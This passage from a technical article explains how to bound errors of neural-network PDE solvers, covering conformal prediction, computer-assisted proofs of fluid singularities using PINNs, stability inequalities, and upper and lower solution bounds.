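The method scales to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, where it certified an upper limit on the temperature the model predicts in a region. This limit does not apply to the actual temperature, because no stability inequality connects the model's output to the real atmosphere.

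### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction requires only some solved examples that were kept out of training, without a stability inequality or access to the equation. Suppose there are 24 such examples and the user wants intervals that contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The user computes the network's error on each example and takes the 23rd smallest as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 25th among all 25 errors, so the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 92 per cent. To cover a whole function, the user can apply the same procedure to the largest error over the domain in each example.

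This guarantee is an average over inputs and over the choice of examples. If storms make up 5 per cent of a forecaster's cases, the intervals can miss every storm and still meet the 90 per cent target. No method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the distribution.

Dovelos compared such intervals with certificates for the reduced-basis networks. Inside the training range, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true impedance in 17 of 18 tests. Outside it, all 14 missed the true value, with errors at least nine times the half-width, while every certified interval contained it.

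Conformal intervals are still useful where no certificate is available. They take almost no computation once the solved examples exist, and they work for any network and any quantity, including measurements of a system with unknown equations. But the user has to justify the assumption that new inputs resemble the solved examples.

### From a certificate to a theorem

In fluid dynamics, mathematicians use the same two ingredients to prove that an exact singular solution exists near a computed one. They usually look for a self-similar blow-up, which keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up. In coordinates that zoom in at the right rate, the blow-up doesn't change over time, so its profile satisfies a steady equation. A PINN can search for the profile and the rate together.

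Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou used a computer-assisted proof to show that a fluid without viscosity can blow up at the wall of a cylinder. That singularity is stable, so small changes to the initial flow do not prevent it. An unstable singularity needs perfectly tuned initial data, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians expect singularities in more realistic fluid equations to be unstable. A simulation that steps forward in time drifts away from an unstable singularity because every rounding error grows. A PINN that solves the steady profile equation avoids this problem.

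*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) used PINNs to find new families of unstable singularities, with an optimiser that uses curvature and extra training stages that reduce the remaining error. The largest residual on a dense grid was about $10^{-13}$ for two solutions of a one-dimensional model, which is close to the limit of double precision. It was between $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-8}$ for flow through porous rock. For the Boussinesq equations, whose solutions behave like a fluid near a boundary, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, compared with about $10^{-3}$ for earlier PINNs. These residuals were measured only at grid points, so they are not yet certificates of accuracy.

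A simplified model shows why a proof needs such accuracy. Let $E$ be the size of the difference between the true flow and the computed profile, in the rescaled coordinates. A typical estimate has the form

$$E'\le -aE+bE^2+\delta,$$

where $a$ is the damping near the profile, $b$ the strength of the nonlinear terms and $\delta$ the size of the profile's residual. If $a^2>4b\delta$, the right-hand side is negative at $E=a/2b$, so a difference that starts below this value can never exceed it. The true flow then stays close to the profile and blows up. For $a=0.1$ and $b=10$, the residual must be below 0.00025. If the damping is ten times weaker, it must be below 0.0000025.

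In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) applied this approach to a fluid without viscosity in unbounded space. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, stalled at a mean-square residual of about $10^{-4}$. Optimisers that use curvature reduced it to about $10^{-10}$. They then replaced the network with a spline, a function made of polynomial pieces, because its derivatives are easy to bound. In the equation for the fluid's rotation about the axis, the network's largest residual at 100 million random points was 0.0036, and they proved with interval arithmetic that the spline's residual is at most 0.0037 everywhere in the computational domain. Haugen and colleagues suggest that their own derivative bounds could make the spline step unnecessary.

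The certified residual does not prove that this profile leads to a blow-up, because the proof of stability is unfinished. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) reduces that proof to a long but finite list of estimates that a computer could check. The team has not yet certified these estimates, and some may need sharpening before the damping outweighs the other terms. Other researchers have proved blow-up for the unforced Euler equations in different ways, but whether this profile belongs to a true singularity remains open.

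### When no usable inequality is known

For many equations, we can bound the residual but lack the stability inequality needed to turn that into a bound on the solution error. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) describes the step from residual error to solution error as largely unresolved.

Sometimes an inequality exists but its constant is very large. The solution of the reaction equation $u'=10u(1-u)$ stays at 0 if it starts at 0, but reaches 0.69 by time 1 if it starts at 0.0001. A network that returns zero for the second problem satisfies the equation exactly and has an initial error of only 0.0001, but its error at time 1 is 0.69. Any valid inequality must therefore have a constant of at least about 6,900.

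Fluids have the same difficulty. If a network's velocity $v$ is exactly divergence-free and its slope never exceeds $G$, a standard energy argument for the Navier–Stokes equations shows that errors grow by a factor of at most $e^{Gt}$. Because $G$ comes from the network, the argument uses only the energy balance of the true solution. This factor is about 7 for a gentle flow with $G=1$ at time 2, but about $5\times10^{21}$ for a more violent flow with $G=10$ at time 5, where even the smallest residual achievable in double precision would not give a useful bound.

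In other cases, the ordinary residual alone cannot bound the error. False solutions of $u_t+u_x^2=0$, such as the dent that grows from nothing, can have an arbitrarily small loss, so a certificate would also have to check the condition that selects the physical solution. For the heat equation run backwards in time, a residual can certify an answer only if the user supplies a bound on the starting temperature.

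For some equations, the error can be bounded without a constant by finding one function above the solution and one below it. If $w(0)\ge u(0)$ and $w'\ge10w(1-w)$ at every time, then $w$ stays above the solution $u$ of the reaction equation. Reversing both inequalities gives a function that stays below $u$. *Learn and Verify* trains networks to satisfy such inequalities for ordinary differential equations, then checks the inequalities with interval arithmetic. The gap between the upper and lower functions is a proven bound on the error, and it can be small even when the equation magnifies errors strongly. The method requires that a solution that starts above another stays above it. This holds for a single first-order equation and for many diffusion equations, but not for wave or fluid equations.
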